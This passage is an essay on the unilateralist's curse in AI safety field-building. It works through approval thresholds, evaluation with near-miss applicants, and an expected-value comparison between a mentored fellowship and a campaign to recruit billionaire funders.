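Nobody has to be selfish or foolish for this to happen. Each group makes an honest estimate of what the action is worth, some estimates are too high, and the group with the highest one acts. If N groups judge independently, and each has a chance p of wrongly approving a harmful action, then

chance that at least one group acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to take a harmful action, there is an 88% chance that at least one does.

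AI safety groups aren't fully independent, since they read the same forums and often share funders. If all 20 always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10%, so the true figure is between 10% and the figure for fully independent groups. But shared mistakes also make it less useful to ask the other groups for their opinion.

The simplest remedy is for the groups to compare their evidence. Sometimes they can't, because they don't know who else is considering the action or because spreading the information is itself dangerous. A group can then set a higher threshold for acting by assuming that it is the most optimistic and asking what the action is worth if every other group has decided against it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, a group that is the only one able to act should do so whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero. If four groups could act, each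 should act only if its estimate is above zero by at least the size of a typical error.

The groups can also vote, or let one of them decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, because height is unrelated to optimism. A single judge with a 10% error rate approves a harmful project 10% of the time, compared with 88% when any of the groups can go ahead alone. AI safety's dependence on one large funder has a similar effect.

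All these remedies block some good projects. Suppose the same 20 groups also consider a good project that looks strange, and each has only a 30% chance of seeing its value. The table compares rules that differ in how many groups must approve a project before anyone acts.

| Approvals needed | Harmful action goes ahead | Good but strange project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 32% | 96% |
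| 5 | 4% | 76% |
| 11 (a majority) | Less than one in a million | 2% |

A majority vote stops nearly all harmful actions, but also nearly all good projects of this kind. Requiring five approvals works much better for these projects. Someone with an odd idea could therefore look for four other groups that would be willing to carry it out themselves. Each group has to judge the idea separately, because four groups that persuaded each other provide little more evidence than one.

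Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice might have worked badly in the past, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. But people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones.

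*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that people already have plenty of reasons to conform and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm. One commenter on that essay suggested a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People would form their views independently, so that agreement is informative, but combine those views before doing anything important.

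Checking a proposal beforehand matters more when later checks are unlikely to catch a mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch them. Armstrong worries more about rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and thinks future AI fits all three. By his reasoning, a student can start an AI safety reading group without asking anyone, because members can leave if it's bad, but someone about to brief a billionaire on superintelligence can't rely on a later check like that.

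### Rules people can apply alone

Most people who start a programme don't hold a vote first, so they also need rules they can use by themselves. One rough test, proposed by Oliver Habryka in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, is whether a programme sends people to places that reward building AI and gaining power, or to places that reward helping others understand the situation. Habryka is fairly confident about predicting which kinds of programme are harmful, but expects many individual organisations to have the opposite effect from others of their kind.

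You can apply this test before a programme has produced results, and it accounts for people's tendency to believe what their jobs reward. But incentives change, and OpenAI would have looked much better in 2015, as a non-profit that planned to publish its research, than it did after it had products to sell. Incentives can also be mixed. Someone who makes videos about AI risk has a job explaining it, but also gains from views, which can reward exaggeration. Habryka himself says that his judgement doesn't reduce to one sentence.

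In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo instead proposes choosing as if you were deciding for a much wider range of people than yourself, because others may copy you and people who reason as you do will often reach the same decision anyway. He designed this rule partly for people who join a race because someone else would have taken their place. He compares their arguments to those of an investor who knows the market is a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts.

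One rule is to imagine that you are deciding for everyone in a group, but it isn't obvious which group to choose. If everyone who cared about AI safety became a recruiter, nobody would be left to do the research, but the field still needs some recruiters. Ngo calls the rule "quite blunt", especially for people in unusual positions, but would still rather they used it too much than too little. It works best for plans that look good only if few others try them, such as starting another careful AI company.

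One commenter in the LessWrong exchange with azergante would avoid high-profile outreach and recruit promising people one at a time. The commenter thought that most people who hear about alignment misunderstand it, and that there are too few billionaires for campaigners to keep practising on them until they explain it well. A recruiter who talks to one person can check what that person understood before approaching the next. However, this is slow and favours people the recruiter already knows.

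Bergal thinks people should judge each intervention by the group it affects. She lists three ways that capacity-building can do harm: giving a broad audience the wrong idea, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, and empowering people who make the field worse. A popular video is more likely to mislead its audience, while a programme for future leaders is more likely to empower the wrong people. Bergal also thinks a near deadline is a reason for some caution about work with high-school students, but much less of one for work with university students.

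Judging programmes separately can miss the harm they do to each other. Habryka thinks the biggest problem with most capacity-building is that it undermines what other capacity-building has done well. For example, a programme that places fifty people at AI companies could look successful but make it harder for campaigners to convince officials that the field is independent of those companies. Bergal expects most efforts by "thoughtful, high-context individuals" to do good, but nearly all founders think they fit that description.

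### A longer test

These rules can help someone drop a bad idea early, but they can't establish whether a promising one works. A fuller test has seven steps:

1. Write down how the project is supposed to help and how it could do harm.
2. Estimate the worst plausible outcome and how likely it is.
3. Check whether anyone could undo that outcome.
4. Run a small version.
5. Find out where the participants are after one year, and again after three.
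6. Compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place.
7. Decide before starting what result would make you stop.

The list of possible harms should include suggestions from people who disagree with the organisers, because they may see risks the organisers would miss. The 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about what the field had done wrong. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably bad, while another thought OpenAI might have done good overall by showing the world what AI can do. Some complained that campaigners sounded too extreme, but David Krueger thought the field was too scared of sensational language.

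Hardly anyone has carried out the sixth step, though it would take little effort. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, none of 17 programmes has published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. All of them score applicants numerically, reject most and keep their contact details, so they could start by sending a few emails. Only two publish the response rate for the surveys they base their claims on.

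AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, paid for an outside assessment. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin) discloses that both directors of the firm that carried it out had taken part in the camp. That is a conflict of interest, but readers at least know about it. Many larger programmes have more money for such an assessment.

Programmes usually ask participants what they would have done otherwise. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked on something else at a technology company. Participants could choose more than one answer, and they were guessing only about what they would have done that winter, not over their careers.

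Comparing fellows with near misses avoids that guesswork. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* defines near misses as people who would have been a good fit if there had been room, and separates them from people who need more training first. Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would make almost any selective programme look good.

A pilot with 20 fellows and 20 near misses would still be too small to measure much. A difference of 15 percentage points, as in the earlier MATS example, would have a margin of error of about 29 points. Pooling pilots of that size from 17 programmes would reduce the margin to about 7 points. Donors would then learn whether such programmes work on average, but not which ones work.

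### A fellowship and a campaign aimed at billionaires

Suppose one group wants to run a mentored fellowship for 100 people, and another wants to persuade 20 billionaires to pay for safety research. Both groups measure benefits and harms in years of work by an established researcher, who costs $200,000 a year.

The fellowship's organisers expect 30 fellows to do safety work they wouldn't have done otherwise. They expect each to be half as productive as an established researcher and to work for six years, so together the fellows would add the equivalent of 90 years of an established researcher's work. The fellowship costs $6 million, which would have paid for 30 years of research. The mentors' lost time and the graduates who go into capabilities work subtract the equivalent of another 10 years.

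The campaign costs $1 million, which would pay for five years of research. Each of the 20 billionaires has a 5% chance of giving $20 million a year for five years, which would pay for 500 years of research, so the campaigners expect one such donor on average.

The worst plausible outcome for both projects is that someone learns how powerful AI could become and starts a company that sets safety back by 5,000 years of work. The organisers put the chance of this at 1 in 50,000 per fellow, because a fellow would have to find investors first. The campaigners put it at 1 in 100 per billionaire, since a billionaire could fund the company alone.

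| Years of research | Fellowship | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 90 | 500 |
| Costs and ordinary harm | −40 | −5 |
| Expected loss from a new AI company | −10 | −1,000 |
| Total | +40 | −505 |

The campaign would break even if the chance for each billionaire were about 1 in 200. Its supporters could reasonably say that 1 in 100 is only a guess, but the field's history suggests that the chance was once even higher. At 1 in 200, it would take 400 billionaires to produce, on average, two cases like Peter Thiel's backing of DeepMind and Elon Musk's of OpenAI. The chance has probably fallen since then, because rich people now hear about AI without a campaign.

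The campaign also does badly on Habryka's test, since a billionaire can gain both money and power by owning a successful AI company. Whether the fellowship passes depends on where its graduates work. By Ngo's rule, the campaigners should imagine 20 groups like theirs, each with its own list of 20 billionaires. If each billionaire has a 1 in 100 chance of starting an AI company, those groups would produce four new AI companies on average.

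Following Bergal's advice to look at the specific group, the campaigners could improve their plan by approaching only people who have already invested heavily in AI, since they already know that it is powerful. If that cuts the chance of a new company to 1 in 500 per person, the expected loss falls to 200 years. Even if these people are only half as likely to donate, the campaign has an expected net gain of 45 years. But they own shares in AI companies, so they may prefer to fund only research that those companies welcome.

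### What a pilot would miss

The formula for the unilateralist's curse also gives the chance that a pilot will include at least one case of a problem. Here N is the number of people in the pilot, and p is the chance that the problem affects any one of them.

| Problem | Chance for each person | Size of pilot | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mentor is too busy to help | 1 in 4 | 20 fellows | 99.7% |
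| A fellow goes into capabilities work | 1 in 10 | 20 fellows | 88% |
| A fellow starts a harmful AI company | 1 in 50,000 | 20 fellows | 0.04% |
| A billionaire starts a harmful AI company | 1 in 100 | 3 billionaires | 3% |

A pilot is a good way to find out whether mentors are too busy, so that the organisers can fix this before they take 100 fellows. Follow-up surveys can reveal problems that take longer to appear, such as a graduate joining a company's safety team in the first year but building its products by the third.

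But the campaigners would probably approach three billionaires in a pilot, see no disasters, and learn almost nothing about the risk that matters most. To be 95% sure that the chance of a disaster was below 1 in 200, they would have to approach about 600 billionaires without one. The fellowship's organisers can't measure their rare risk either, so they have to rely on the argument that a fellow needs investors, and on the fact that the fellowship would still break even if the risk were five times their guess.

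Early results can also mislead even when the rare event happens during the pilot. In 2016, a year after Musk helped found OpenAI, a campaigner who had introduced him to AI risk could have reported that a billionaire was backing a non-profit devoted to safe AI. Ben Hoffman was already arguing in 2017 that OpenAI had made things worse, but the products that set off the investment boom came years later.

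### When to stop

The fellowship's organisers can work out a stopping rule from their own figures. The fellowship breaks even if about 17% of its fellows do safety work they wouldn't have done otherwise, so the organisers could promise to close it if a comparison with narrowly rejected applicants shows a lower share.

They shouldn't apply that rule to the first 20 fellows alone. If the true share is 30%, the measured share would fall below 17% by chance about one time in five, and they would close a good programme. With four groups of that size, the risk of this mistake falls to about 4%, but they may spend longer running a programme that doesn't work. People who expect AI to outclass human researchers in 2028 can't wait for a three-year follow-up, so they would have to decide on the one-year results.

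A stopping rule is much less useful to the campaigners than to the fellowship, which can close. Ending the campaign won't undo what a billionaire has learned from a conversation or stop a company he has already started. The campaigners could stop at an earlier warning sign, such as a guest asking which AI laboratory to invest in, but a guest who already plans to start his own laboratory may not ask.

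Organisers also find reasons to ignore their own rules. Ngo therefore wants people to state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and later to admit those beliefs were wrong or explain why they no longer matter. He thinks if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, the company's employees and the rest of the field could have responded appropriately when it began advancing them.

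He would rather these statements came from individuals than from organisations, because it is easier to hold one person to a promise. Vague statements won't help much, since a founder who promises to stop if the programme "isn't having enough impact" can always decide that it is. A promise to close after the fourth cohort if the share is below 17% is harder to explain away.
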